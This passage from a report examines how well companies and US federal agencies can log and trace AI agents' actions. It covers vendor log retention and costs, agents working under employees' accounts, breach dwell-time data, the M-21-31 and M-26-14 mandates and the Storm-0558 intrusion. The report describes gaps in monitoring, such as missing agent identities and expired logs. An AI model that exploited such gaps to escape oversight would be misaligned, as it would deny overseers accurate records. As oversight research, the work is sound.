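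The price of logging an agent depends on which company supplies it. Salesforce told VentureBeat that the Agentforce tools come at no extra cost, but Salesforce's *An Architect's Guide to Event Monitoring* states that the full range of user activity logs requires an additional subscription. A company may therefore get detailed records of a Salesforce agent for free but have to pay for equally detailed records of an outside agent that edits the same customer data. Microsoft includes Copilot logs in its standard service but charges per record for other companies' AI applications, and the customer must first enable that billing. Extra charges for logs have previously left some Microsoft customers without the records they needed to detect a break-in.

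Microsoft keeps Copilot logs for 180 days by default. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, which is 181 to 184 days, so a deployer that relied on the default would lose its logs one to four days too early. According to Topedia, customers with Microsoft's E5 license can keep logs of administrators' actions for up to 365 days.

### Agents under people's accounts

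Microsoft describes three ways for an agent to get access: on behalf of a user, as an application, or with a user identity of its own. An agent acting on behalf of a user can do no more than that user can, which limits the damage, but the log may contain only the user's name. If the agent acts as an application, the log identifies the software but may not show who asked for the work. An agent with its own user identity is as easy to trace as an employee, provided the company records who is responsible for it.

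The most useful log entry names both the agent and the person. GitLab lists the type of agent in each session and lets a reviewer search by the user who started it. Copilot entries can also include both. Microsoft has added a field to the logs of Entra ID, its sign-in system, that separates agents from people, but its value depends on the type of account. If the wholesaler's agent signs in with a clerk's ordinary account, the log will mark its actions as "notAgentic." This could be worse than having no field, because an investigator might rule out the agent and blame the clerk.

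Many companies probably can't reliably tell agents from people in their logs. Stojan cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note in which 43% of organizations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under a person's identity. In the same note, 68% could not reliably distinguish agents' actions from people's. These figures are rough because the note combines vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods, and it is labeled as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed.

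Arkose Labs, which observed AI agent sessions from the receiving end, classified 77.4% of them as legitimate. Stojan reports that 97.7% of those legitimate sessions carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. If the wholesaler's agent placed a wrong order on a supplier's website, the supplier's logs would probably not help identify the agent.

### One task across three services

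The wholesaler's agent could also handle a request about prices. A customer writes that its agreed discount is 15%, not 5%. The agent reads the email in Microsoft 365, raises the discount in the customer's Salesforce record, and edits the online shop's pricing file, which the wholesaler keeps in GitLab. But the edit mistakenly gives every customer in the region 15% off. Seven months later, an accountant notices that profits in that region have fallen.

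The agent comes from an outside company. A clerk connected it to her email and to Salesforce, and a developer gave it an access key for GitLab. The accountant works backward from the pricing file:

| Service | What the accountant finds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | The developer's account changed the file at 14:07 | That an agent made the change, and why |
| Salesforce | The clerk's account raised one customer's discount at 14:06 | The email that prompted the change, and whether the clerk or the agent made it |
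| Microsoft 365 | No log entries, because the 180 days have passed | Which emails the agent read before it made the changes |

GitLab's session log covers GitLab's own agents, so a change that an outside agent makes with a developer's key would probably look like the developer's own work. The developer may remember using the agent, but may also have left the company by the time someone reviews the change.

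Even if he remembers, nothing in the GitLab entry points to Salesforce, so the accountant can only look for changes made at about the same time. That would work if the agent handled one request that afternoon. But if it handled 60 an hour, several discounts may have changed within a few minutes, and she can't be sure which one led to the edit. The customer's email may still be in the mailbox, but she would have to guess which of that day's messages the agent had acted on.

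The agent's provider may still have a record that links all three steps, and may be willing to share it. Otherwise, the accountant needs an identifier that appears in all three services, and more detailed logs in any one of them would not replace it. If the agent had written the email's number into the Salesforce record and the description of the GitLab change, she could have traced the error in minutes. The agent would also need its own account in each service, so that nobody mistook its work for an employee's.

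### Whether central platforms make agents easier to track

Agents may be easier to list than ordinary applications. An agent that changes customer records or sends email needs access to the systems that handle them, and a company has far fewer of those systems than applications. Each system can keep a list of what is connected to it, including agents the company never bought.

Microsoft's Agent 365 shows customers their active agents, with each agent's owner, recent activity and level of risk. It automatically turns on auditing for each agent that a customer creates in it, covering the agent's interactions with people, tools and other agents. It costs $15 per user per month and is also included in one of Microsoft's larger subscriptions. In June 2026, Okta (2026) announced a test program to secure the access of Anthropic's Claude to applications such as Asana, Atlassian and Figma. If this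 works, a company could manage those connections in one place instead of leaving them to each employee.

Companies also appear to be bringing more automated accounts under central control. *Businesses at Work 2026* (Smith, 2026) reports that the number of centrally managed service accounts in Okta's data grew 650% in a year. But without the starting number or the number of unmanaged accounts, it is impossible to know how much of the gap this closed.

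Okta's sign-on records from more than 20,000 organizations suggest that few companies will have only one such platform. Most enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026, and the share using only one had fallen by 1.2 percentage points since May. Checking three platforms is still much easier than checking hundreds of applications, but the data doesn't show that most agents run on a few platforms. It doesn't cover personal accounts or AI models that companies reach through cloud providers. Okta also found that Microsoft 365 has over ten times as many monthly users as Anthropic's products, but it classes all of Microsoft 365 as an AI application, so the Microsoft figure includes people who only read their email.

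Central lists also have gaps. Microsoft's overview covers agents with activity in the last 30 days, so an agent that prepares quarterly tax returns would be missing most of the time. A browser extension or an agent in an employee's personal account may never appear. Central platforms will probably help much more with agents that companies set up deliberately than with those that employees bring in themselves.

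A company can narrow this gap by requiring an administrator to approve every new OAuth connection. The salesperson could no longer connect her email to an agent without anyone knowing. But someone has to review each request, and Smith reports that the average number of access requests per company more than doubled in the past year.

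## Breach investigations and how long detection takes

A company can list all its software and collect every log, yet still not notice that something is wrong. Surveys and inventories seldom reveal such failures, but investigations of break-ins can. Intruders usually leave traces, and investigators can often use them to work out the dwell time, which is how long the break-in went unnoticed.

### How investigators date a break-in

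An investigation starts with whatever made the company ask for help, such as an alert, a ransom note or a call from the police. The investigators then work backward until they find no earlier trace of the intruder. If he copied files from a server on 20 June, they look for how he reached the server, and may find that he first logged in with a stolen password on 6 June. If the company noticed the copying the day it happened, the dwell time, which runs from the first login to detection, is 14 days.

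*Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos' annual report on attacks, draws on 661 cases. Sophos examined the timeline of each case, recorded the details in 52 standard fields and asked the lead investigator about anything unclear. It dropped cases that might have identified a customer or that it couldn't clarify, so companies with the worst logs may be underrepresented.

Dwell time is a reasonable test of whether anyone reads the logs, because a company that reads them promptly should find intruders sooner. But dwell time can be long because the system recorded nothing, nobody read the entries, or an analyst read them and dismissed them. A short dwell time may only mean that the attacker revealed the break-in by demanding a ransom. Expired logs also make dwell time look shorter than it was. If the company in the example had kept logs for only a week, investigators might have dated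 the break-in to 13 June.

### From 416 days to 14

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of breach investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, a Google company. The median dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Earlier editions put it at 416 days in 2011, 205 in 2014, 99 in 2016, 24 in 2020 and a low of 10 in 2023. The 2025 median is about a thirtieth of the 2011 figure.

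Some of this improvement is due to a change in the attackers. Ransomware groups have to reveal themselves to get paid, and Mandiant found that the attackers themselves informed the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. Much of Mandiant's early work concerned espionage, where attackers want to stay hidden as long as possible. The median detection time for espionage in 2025 was still 122 days, between a quarter and a third of the 2011 figure.

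The share of victims that find the evidence themselves is a more direct sign of better monitoring. It rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025, while the share told by an outsider, such as the police or another company, fell from 43% to 34%. Attackers informed the other 14% in both years, so the rise did not come from attackers announcing themselves less often. However, internal detection may also include cases where an employee finds her files encrypted, so the share of victims that caught the intruder by reading logs may be lower than 52%.

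### Why other reports give 3, 183 or 247 days

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) is at least as widely quoted as Mandiant's, and the periods it reports are many times longer. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, organizations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, the first increase after five years of improvement. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a news article, divides the total into 183 days to identify the breach, the only part comparable with dwell time, and 64 days to contain it.

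| Source | Time | What it measures | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 3 days | Median time from first access to detection | 661 cases, 84% from organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees |
| Mandiant | 14 days | Median time from first access to detection | Targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025 |
| IBM | 183 days | Mean time to identify a breach | 602 breached organizations |
| IBM | 247 days | Mean time to identify and contain a breach | The same 602 organizations |

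IBM's figure is also a mean, so a few very long cases can raise it a lot. If nine companies each find an intruder in 14 days and a tenth takes 400 days, the median is 14 days but the mean is about 53.

This can't explain the whole gap. Mandiant's median means that half of its cases took 14 days or less. For the mean to reach 183 days, the other half would have to average at least 352 days. That is unlikely when even the espionage cases had a median of 122 days, so the two reports must also cover different kinds of breaches or date them differently. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), describes IBM's data as a survey, so IBM's times probably depend on what the breached organizations reported, while Mandiant's come from its own investigations.

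Sophos has the shortest times because 69% of its cases come from customers who pay it to monitor their systems continuously. The median was two days for these customers and five for companies that called Sophos in after an attack. Monitoring probably accounts for part of the difference, but companies that pay for it may also have better security in general. SecurityBrief UK reports that Sophos's overall median had earlier fallen from four days to two because Sophos added its monitoring customers to the data, which would lower the median even if detection got no faster.

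### Break-ins that are not in the data

Many break-ins never reach these reports. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. In an appendix, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains that a breach appears in the data only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed it, a contributor had access to the record and the record met Verizon's standards.

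The missing cases bias the median dwell time in both directions. An intruder who hasn't been found has no dwell time yet, but would raise the median if found after three years. A company whose staff stop an intruder within an hour has little reason to hire Mandiant, so that short dwell time is likely to be missing too. Companies that do hire investigators can afford them and usually have a serious problem.

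Detection times can also change because the mix of cases changes. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and to North Koreans who got remote jobs under false identities. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers it observed in 2025, up from 8% in 2024. The typical company may therefore have been no slower to detect a given kind of attack.

### From detection to repair

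Containing a breach after it is detected can take months; IBM's figure is 64 days. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that in-house teams identified and contained breaches about 15% faster than outside providers. Sophos's results suggest that outside monitoring, which most small companies rely on, is still better than none.

Verizon's data on software flaws gives a better idea of how much repair work companies can handle. It covers flaws that attackers are known to exploit, at more than 13,000 organizations. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, and the share that organizations fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. Meanwhile, the median number of such flaws per organization rose from 11 to 16.

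Companies fixed 63.7 million instances of these flaws before the US government listed the flaws as exploited, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share fixed this early fell from 17% to 12%. In each year from 2022 to 2025, between 60% and 70% of instances were still open a week after detection, despite new tools and procedures. Verizon suggests that this may be close to the limit of what companies can do with their current resources.

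The pattern in installing updates matches the workload calculations, although the work is different from reviewing an agent's actions. Problems with accounts can take even longer to fix. In a smaller set of data on outside suppliers' cloud systems, it took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions. An auditor who objected to the wholesaler's shared account might find it still in use at the next audit.

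### Missing and expired logs

Investigators often lack the logs they need. Sophos (2023) reported that logs were missing in nearly 42% of the attacks it had studied since January 2022. In 82% of those cases, criminals had disabled or erased them.

Missing logs ranked second among the weaknesses that Sophos's investigators found, according to its 2026 report. The report does not give an exact share, but it must lie between 29% and 59% of cases, the figures for the weaknesses ranked just below and just above. The main reason was that logs were unavailable. Cases in which the company had not kept its logs long enough doubled in a year, mostly because of firewalls that by default store logs for seven days, or in some cases 24 hours.

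When logs are missing, investigators may learn that something happened but not how. In 42% of Sophos's cases, they could tell that the attacker had used compromised credentials, such as a stolen password, but not how the attacker got them. In some ransomware cases, they couldn't tell whether the attacker had copied any data. Mandiant warns that a company in this position may have to assume the worst and announce a larger theft than actually occurred.

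Ordinary retention periods are also too short for the longest intrusions. Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives attackers continued access to network equipment, had an average dwell time of 393 days. A company that keeps logs for 90 days, which Mandiant calls standard, would have lost the first 303 days of the average case. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that such companies are "completely blind" to how the attacker got in. Even in the median espionage case, a company with 90-day retention would have lost the first month of records.

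The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would cover the median espionage case. But six months is almost exactly the 183 days that IBM's respondents took, on average, to identify a breach. A deployer that kept logs for only the minimum period and took 183 days to notice an agent's error would start looking for the relevant entries at about the time they were due to be deleted. Mandiant recommends keeping administrators' logs from network devices for at least a year, but one year is less than the BRICKSTORM average.

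Keeping logs longer helps only if the device recorded any. Attackers use BRICKSTORM on equipment that can't run ordinary security software and has little storage, so some of the longest dwell times reflect gaps in recording more than a failure to read logs.

### What attackers and agents have in common

Agents' errors should be easier to trace than break-ins because attackers erase logs and change the dates on files, while most agents don't try to hide what they do. If a company's agents have no write access to logs, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, the evidence should survive. In Sophos's 2023 data, attackers disabled or erased logs in about 34% of all cases, and logs were missing for other reasons in about 8%. Sophos now names general unavailability as the main cause of missing logs. That problem affects records of agents just as much, so the absence of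 tampering is less of an advantage than it would have been in 2023.

An agent's mistake may raise no alert, because the agent has valid access and its activity looks normal without any effort to disguise it. Mandiant reports that some attackers stay hidden for more than a year by using legitimate accounts and built-in tools, which makes their activity resemble an administrator's normal work.

The closest parallel is the North Koreans who got remote jobs under stolen identities. Accomplices kept their company laptops at local addresses so that the workers appeared to be in the right country, and their employers gave them accounts and access to systems. Verizon estimates that they used about 15,000 identities, typically three to five each, which implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers, but it stresses that this is very uncertain. Most of the known activity was aimed at earning salaries, and some workers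 were among their employers' best new recruits.

The median dwell time in these cases was 122 days, the same as for espionage. For about four months, colleagues and managers saw the work and the company's systems recorded it, but nobody realized who was doing it. Because the work was good, colleagues and managers had little reason to ask. Amazon, which stopped more than 1,800 attempts by such workers, identified them by a delay in their typing.

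The parallel with the North Korean workers is strongest for agents that nobody has listed or that work under an employee's account, because their actions also look legitimate and the log also contains the wrong name. It is weaker for a known agent that makes a mistake. The 122 days measure how long it took to discover a false identity, and many of the workers may have done nothing visibly wrong in that time. A mistake such as a false address in a customer database causes a visible problem as soon as someone ships goods to that address, so it may be discovered sooner.

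Employees' honest mistakes are a better guide to that kind of error. Verizon counted 1,750 breaches that resulted from them, including sending data to the wrong recipient and leaving a database open to the internet. The employees had no reason to hide from monitoring, yet outsiders typically found some of the most common kinds of error. Security researchers find most of the open databases, and a company that publishes private data by accident typically finds out from customers who have searched for their own names online. Mistakes that staff noticed and corrected in time never became breaches, so these cases overstate how often companies miss errors. But they show that a mistake nobody has hidden can still go unnoticed until it affects someone outside the company.

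Verizon also describes an inexpensive way to find misuse by people with legitimate access: reviewing their recent activity when they resign or lose their jobs. Its data includes many breaches found this way. A deployer could likewise review an agent's activity when it retires the agent or replaces the model behind it. The review would come too late to prevent harm, but it would ensure a definite time for someone to check what the agent had done.

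Few companies seem to watch automated accounts continuously. Baker Donelson reports that only 46% of the organizations in IBM's survey secure the accounts and keys that software uses in AI workflows, and that 36% of those monitor how the accounts behave. If the organizations that don't secure these accounts don't monitor them either, the overall share that does is about 17%. IBM recommends that companies make agents' actions auditable and traceable to a person.

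### How much can happen before detection

Criminals often divide an attack between one group that breaks in and a second that steals data or demands a ransom. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group used to sell access afterward, but now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group still needs more than 22 seconds to finish its attack, but a security team that once had a working day to respond to a minor alert may now have no time to do so before the second group gets access.

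Mandiant therefore advises companies to treat routine alerts about malicious software as urgent. This makes sense for each alert, but small teams cope with large numbers of alerts by sorting them by priority, and the advice undermines that sorting. If the company with 200 agents treated every alert from its detector this way, it would have 1,009 urgent alerts a day, about 1,000 of them false.

Even quick detection can come after the damage. In Sophos's cases, attackers typically stole data about 79 hours after they got in, and the victim detected the attack less than two hours later. Attackers also preferred to act when few people were watching, and 88% of the ransomware attacks began encrypting files outside business hours. AI agents don't time their work to avoid notice, but those that run overnight will make some of their mistakes then too.

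In the earlier example, each agent takes 500 actions a day. If one of them started making errors and the company needed 14 days to notice, the agent would have taken 7,000 actions by then. With Sophos's figure of three days, it would have taken 1,500. The company would then have to work out which of those actions were wrong and which later decisions relied on them.

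## Government audits of a logging mandate

If organizations lose evidence because they keep too few logs, a government could order them to keep more. The US government gave its own agencies such an order in 2021 and withdrew it in 2026. In between, auditors checked the agencies' progress, so the order is the closest thing to a test of whether a logging mandate works.

### The order after SolarWinds

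In a campaign that began in September 2019, foreign attackers broke into SolarWinds, a company whose network management software was common in federal agencies. An executive order of May 2021 called for better logs to help agencies detect and investigate such attacks. That August, Shalanda Young, then acting director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set out the details in memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021). OMB is the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and security policies.

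Young ranked types of logs by their value for detecting threats and gave agencies two years to collect them all. Agencies had one year to reach the basic tier, which covered the most valuable logs, 18 months to reach the intermediate tier, and until 27 August 2023 to reach the advanced tier.

Even the basic tier covered logs from sign-in systems, email filters, network equipment, the major cloud services, and computers running Windows, macOS or Linux. Agencies had to send these logs to central systems almost immediately, protect them from tampering, and alert the responsible staff if logging stopped. The advanced tier added software to detect unusual behavior in every account, including accounts that no person uses. That would cover an AI agent's account, although Young wrote the memorandum before agents were common.

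Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage, where analysts can use them easily, and 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. That is apparently 30 months in all, five times the EU AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems. The main exception was packet captures, full copies of network traffic, which agencies had to keep for only 72 hours. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) pointed out that agencies were unlikely to detect a breach within that time, so the copies might not be worth their cost. In half of Mandiant's 2025 cases, detection took 14 days or more.

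Young told agencies to estimate within 60 days what resources they lacked, but the memorandum did not provide any money.

### Three agencies out of 23

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 23 large civilian agencies in *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023). The table shows their progress as of August 2023, when all should have reached the advanced tier.

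| Tier | Logs the agency must have | Deadline | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not effective (0) | Only some or none of the most valuable | None | 17 |
| Basic (1) | All of the most valuable | August 2022 | 3 |
| Intermediate (2) | Those of intermediate value as well | February 2023 | 0 |
| Advanced (3) | All required logs | August 2023 | 3 |

Only three agencies reached the advanced tier: the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited their progress to work begun before the memorandum, so two years may be too short for an agency that starts from nothing. The 17 agencies at the lowest tier included the Justice Department, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, whose component CISA was supposed to help the other agencies.

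The scoring makes the agencies look worse than they were. An agency stayed at tier 0 until all its systems met the basic requirements. One official told GAO that his agency was still at tier 0 after meeting 98% of the requirements. The Justice Department was also at tier 0, although its inspector general had given its incident response the highest possible rating the year before. The 17 agencies at tier 0 include some that had nearly finished and perhaps others that had barely started.

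GAO's audit is still stronger evidence than the vendors' surveys of companies, because GAO has nothing to sell and compared agencies with a standard that OMB had published two years earlier. However, GAO's tier ratings came from OMB's information, and the rest of the audit relied on agencies' documents, questionnaires and interviews. Agencies have little reason to report failures that didn't happen, so the 17 low ratings are more credible than the three high ones.

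The tiers measure whether agencies record events and keep the logs, but they are a poor indicator of whether anyone reads the logs. GAO's questionnaire included an item on analyzing logs and alerts for suspicious activity, but GAO combined it with other incident preparations into one overall rating, on which all 23 agencies did well.

The results are also hard to apply to private companies. Federal agencies have more old equipment and more kinds of systems to log than most companies do. The wholesaler would have far fewer logs to collect, but it probably has no one assigned to collect them.

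### Staff, storage and money

Agencies gave GAO several reasons for missing the deadlines. Officials at 17 of the 23 agencies mentioned funding or other resource constraints, and 17 agencies needed more storage. Twelve had trouble with gaps in their technology or with complex and outdated systems. One agency estimated that it would need more than nine years, or enough extra money for contractors, to handle the new work.

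Eight agencies said they had too few staff to meet the logging requirements. An official at one of them estimated that the team responsible for storing and analyzing the data would have to triple in size. More broadly, 16 of 24 agencies, including the Defense Department, wanted more people for incident response. Six had vacancies in their security operations centers.

One agency collected more than 7 terabytes of logs a day and would have had to collect 70 to comply with the mandate. At the $2 per gigabyte assumed for the 200-agent example, loading 70 terabytes a day into a SIEM would cost about $51 million a year, compared with about $5 million for 7 terabytes. The agency could have put some of the data in cheaper storage, but most of it had to stay easy to use for a year.

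Agents would add little to these amounts. Even the largest records in the 200-agent example, 520 gigabytes a day, are less than 1% of 70 terabytes. The agencies' storage problems therefore don't show that a deployer can't afford to log its agents. The agencies' shortage of staff is more relevant to deployers.

GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully implement the logging requirements. It left out the three that had already done so and the US Agency for International Development, which had received the same recommendation from its own inspector general. Most of the 19 agreed. The Environmental Protection Agency planned to finish in August 2024 and the Labor Department in September 2024. The Energy Department planned to finish in 2028, and only where compliance was technically feasible.

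All 19 recommendations were still open in May 2026, according to GAO's public record. GAO kept each one open because the agency "had not provided sufficient evidence", so some agencies may have complied, or come close, without proving it. But six agencies eventually carried out all 28 recommendations that GAO made to them on incident response in 2014.

### A smaller requirement

On 22 May 2026, OMB's new director, Russell Vought, rescinded the mandate with immediate effect. In the replacement memorandum, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), he acknowledged that the old one had improved agencies' foundational capabilities. But he wrote that some requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of data with no clear use, "proved neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies." He gave no cost figures.

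The two purposes of logs under M-26-14 are to monitor networks in real time and to investigate suspected break-ins. Every agency must meet a baseline, and each decides what else to log based on its risks. Agencies must keep logs searchable for six months, meaning analysts can use them immediately. They must also keep logs retrievable for a year, meaning analysts can use them after some preparation, such as moving them out of an archive.

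The minimum period for keeping most logs thus fell from 30 months to 12. The new minimum is four weeks shorter than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion Mandiant reported, which the old one would have covered.

The baseline also requires agencies to be able to tell from their logs which identity performed an operation and what it accessed, changed or destroyed. Such logs would not distinguish an AI agent from a clerk who shares its account. Vought discusses AI as a tool for attackers and defenders but does not separately require agencies to record what their own AI agents do.

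The new maturity levels apply to each information system, and agencies report what percentage of their systems are at each level. The reports will now show the difference between an agency with 98% of its systems in order and one with none. But each system is rated at the level of its weakest element, and M-26-14 does not state how many systems must reach a level for the agency to meet a deadline.

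| Level | Equipment and software in the inventory | Share of the inventory with usable logs | Baseline requirements covered by alerts | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (1) | 70% | 50% | Under 50% | 6 months retrievable |
| Intermediate (2) | 80% | 80% | 50–70% | 12 months retrievable |
| Advanced (3) | 90% | 90% | At least 70% | 3 months searchable, 12 retrievable |
| Optimal (4) | 95% | 95% | At least 95% | 6 months searchable, 12 retrievable |

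The second percentage applies only to items in the inventory, so the two must be multiplied. At the Basic level, an agency could have usable logs for as little as 35% of a system's equipment and software (70% × 50%). The minimum is 64% at Intermediate, 81% at Advanced and 90% at Optimal. To calculate the first percentage, however, the agency needs to know how much equipment it has, including items missing from its inventory.

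The memorandum's retention requirements are inconsistent. The baseline requires six months of searchable logs, but the Advanced level requires only three. Only the Optimal level matches the baseline, and it has no deadline. An agency could therefore reach the Advanced level on time and still not meet the memorandum's minimum.

Agencies also reach higher levels by generating more alerts and regularly adjusting the rules behind them. But the levels don't measure how many alerts analysts review or how quickly. If an agency turns on alerts for 70% of the requirements without hiring more analysts, its score will rise even if most of the alerts go unread.

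### What has happened since

M-26-14 gave CISA 90 days to publish a logging reference architecture, a guide to putting the new rules into practice. CISA published it on 20 August 2026, the last permitted day, according to Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, a blog post from a technology vendor. The agencies' deadlines run from that date:

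| Requirement | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a logging plan | 90 days | 18 November 2026 |
| Reach Basic | 120 days | 18 December 2026 |
| Reach Intermediate | 180 days | 16 February 2027 |
| Reach Advanced | 320 days | 6 July 2027 |

*CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) also gives 18 November as the due date for the plans. As of early December 2026, the first deadline for reaching a maturity level is two weeks away, so it is too early for auditors to judge the results.

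CISA's guide covers whether logs are usable in more depth than the maturity levels do. Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, reports that CISA warns a fully connected log source can still be useless if its data arrives late, lacks important details or has unreliable timestamps. The guide includes a checklist for testing whether logging works in practice, which private companies could also use. Like Crowley, CISA warns about the cost of loading everything into a SIEM. It also advises against keeping the only lasting record there, because the software may discard details during processing.

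The guide also covers AI that sorts or investigates alerts. Zorz reports that agencies should treat the AI's output as an interpretation of the logs, keep the original records with it, and have people review actions with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences. This limits how many of the missing staff AI can replace.

Agencies may also get less help than they need. M-26-14 makes CISA responsible for technical support. In October, however, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA was rebuilding after staffing cuts and planned to spend a year reviewing its services.

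### Too demanding or too little money

Vought's explanation is that the old mandate required too much, and Hemant Baidwan, a former acting security chief at the Department of Homeland Security, agrees. In GovCIO Media & Research's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security*, he called the new memorandum a "practical reset" that agencies' security chiefs had wanted for some time. His former department was one of the 17 at tier 0, so he knows the difficulties well but also has a reason to blame the rule.

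Signs of this problem appeared while the mandate was in force. Nextgov reported that in December 2022, after the first deadline had passed, CISA advised agencies to start with their most valuable systems and collect logs where they would help most. The Department of Health and Human Services later told GAO that it would welcome updated guidance on which logs CISA considered critical. Young had also told agencies in the memorandum to start with their most important systems, but doing so did not raise an agency's tier until it had finished the rest.

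Nick Leiserson, a think tank executive who worked on cybersecurity policy in the Biden administration, objected that OMB had canceled the old rules before the new guidance existed. In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*, he warned that agencies would have no reason to budget for logging or prioritize it for six months or more. The plans were due 180 days after the old mandate ended, so his estimate was about right. But agencies still had the logging systems they had built, and it is unclear whether any agency cut back on logging.

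The best evidence that money mattered comes from another requirement in the same audit, that agencies install endpoint detection software. By August 2023, 16 of the 23 agencies reported that this software covered at least 80% of their devices. CISA had set aside $257 million to help agencies with the software and a related monitoring program, while GAO describes no fund specifically for logging.

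The comparison is not entirely fair, because the target was 80% for endpoint detection but every required log on every system for logging. The agency that had met 98% of the basic logging requirements would have passed an 80% test. Both explanations may therefore be partly right, and agencies might have done much better with either more money or a lower target.

Covering the cost of logs may not have been enough. In 2024, CISA and Microsoft tested free access to more detailed logs with a few agencies and later extended it to all agencies, according to Federal News Network. Agencies no longer had to pay for these logs, but they still had to store and analyze the data, and GAO's recommendations stayed open for two more years.

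Weak enforcement may also be part of the problem. A separate audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that more than 75% of civilian agencies missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud services (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). The inspector general noted that CISA has no power to compel agencies to follow its directives. Neither of OMB's logging memorandums sets a penalty for being late. Securing cloud services is a different task from logging, but the failure rate was similar, so the volume of logging data can't be the only reason agencies miss security deadlines.

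Chris Henderson, security chief at Huntress Labs, told GovCIO Media & Research that the old mandate took too little account of how important each system was. But he worries that under the new approach agencies will neglect vulnerable systems they consider low-risk, and that slow federal budgeting will delay the money for new tools. An AI agent with access to several systems could make such neglect more harmful, since an error that starts in a closely monitored system may do its damage in one that the agency hardly logs.

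The coming deadlines could help settle the dispute. If most agencies reach the Advanced level by July 2027 without much new money, the old mandate probably required too much. If they miss the deadline and again cite shortages of staff and funding, lowering the requirements was not enough. But agencies will measure their own progress, so the answer will be more reliable after GAO checks the 19 open recommendations against the new rules, as it plans to do.

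## Incidents where logs were missing or made the difference

The new federal maturity levels measure whether an agency has logs, but not whether the logs help when something goes wrong. Published accounts of incidents can show whether logs helped, because they trace a failure from its first step to its repair, though they can't show how common such failures are. Four incidents between 2023 and 2026 have accounts detailed enough to tell which of the five capacities worked and which failed.

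### The log that cost extra

In May and June 2023, a hacking group with links to China read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. Microsoft, which ran the email service, calls the group Storm-0558. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a group of US officials and private experts that studied major incidents, interviewed 20 organizations for the review.

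The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft used to create the tokens that prove a user has signed in. With it, the group could make its own tokens. These tokens should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made them work for business and government mailboxes too. The email service therefore treated the intruders as users who had signed in properly.

The State Department noticed first, on 15 June, when its security operations center saw unusual activity in its mailboxes. The next day the center got several alerts from a rule that its analysts had nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The rule checked MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. The analysts had worked out which applications normally opened the department's mail, and the rule raised an alert when that pattern changed.

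Big Yellow Taxi had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have passed for normal. The analysts rated the alerts as only moderately serious, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. By 27 June, Microsoft had traced the intrusion to the stolen key and shut the group out of every mailbox it had opened.

According to the dates State gave the FBI, the group had been in its mailboxes since 13 June, so detection took two days. The Commerce Department learned of its own break-in from Microsoft on 23 June, 17 days after the group first got in. State's logs therefore also limited the harm to other victims, although the group downloaded about 60,000 of State's emails.

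The State Department could write the rule only because it had bought Microsoft's premium license. Few if any of the other victims had that license. CISA later recreated part of the attack and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log, so any victim with that log had a chance of detecting the attack.

Most of them would have had only a small chance of spotting the intruders in the log. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations analyzed this very large log in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult. The State Department's team, by contrast, had spent three years dealing with suspicious access to mailboxes. The wholesaler could have had the same log and still missed the intruders.

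The missing logs also hampered the investigation after the break-in was discovered. Microsoft switched on premium logging for Commerce, but this recorded only new activity. Microsoft initially gave Commerce 21 June as the date of the theft, but logs later showed access on 6 June. British victims didn't have the log either, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. The centre spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices because Microsoft's initial advice led it to suspect that the group was stealing tokens from those devices.

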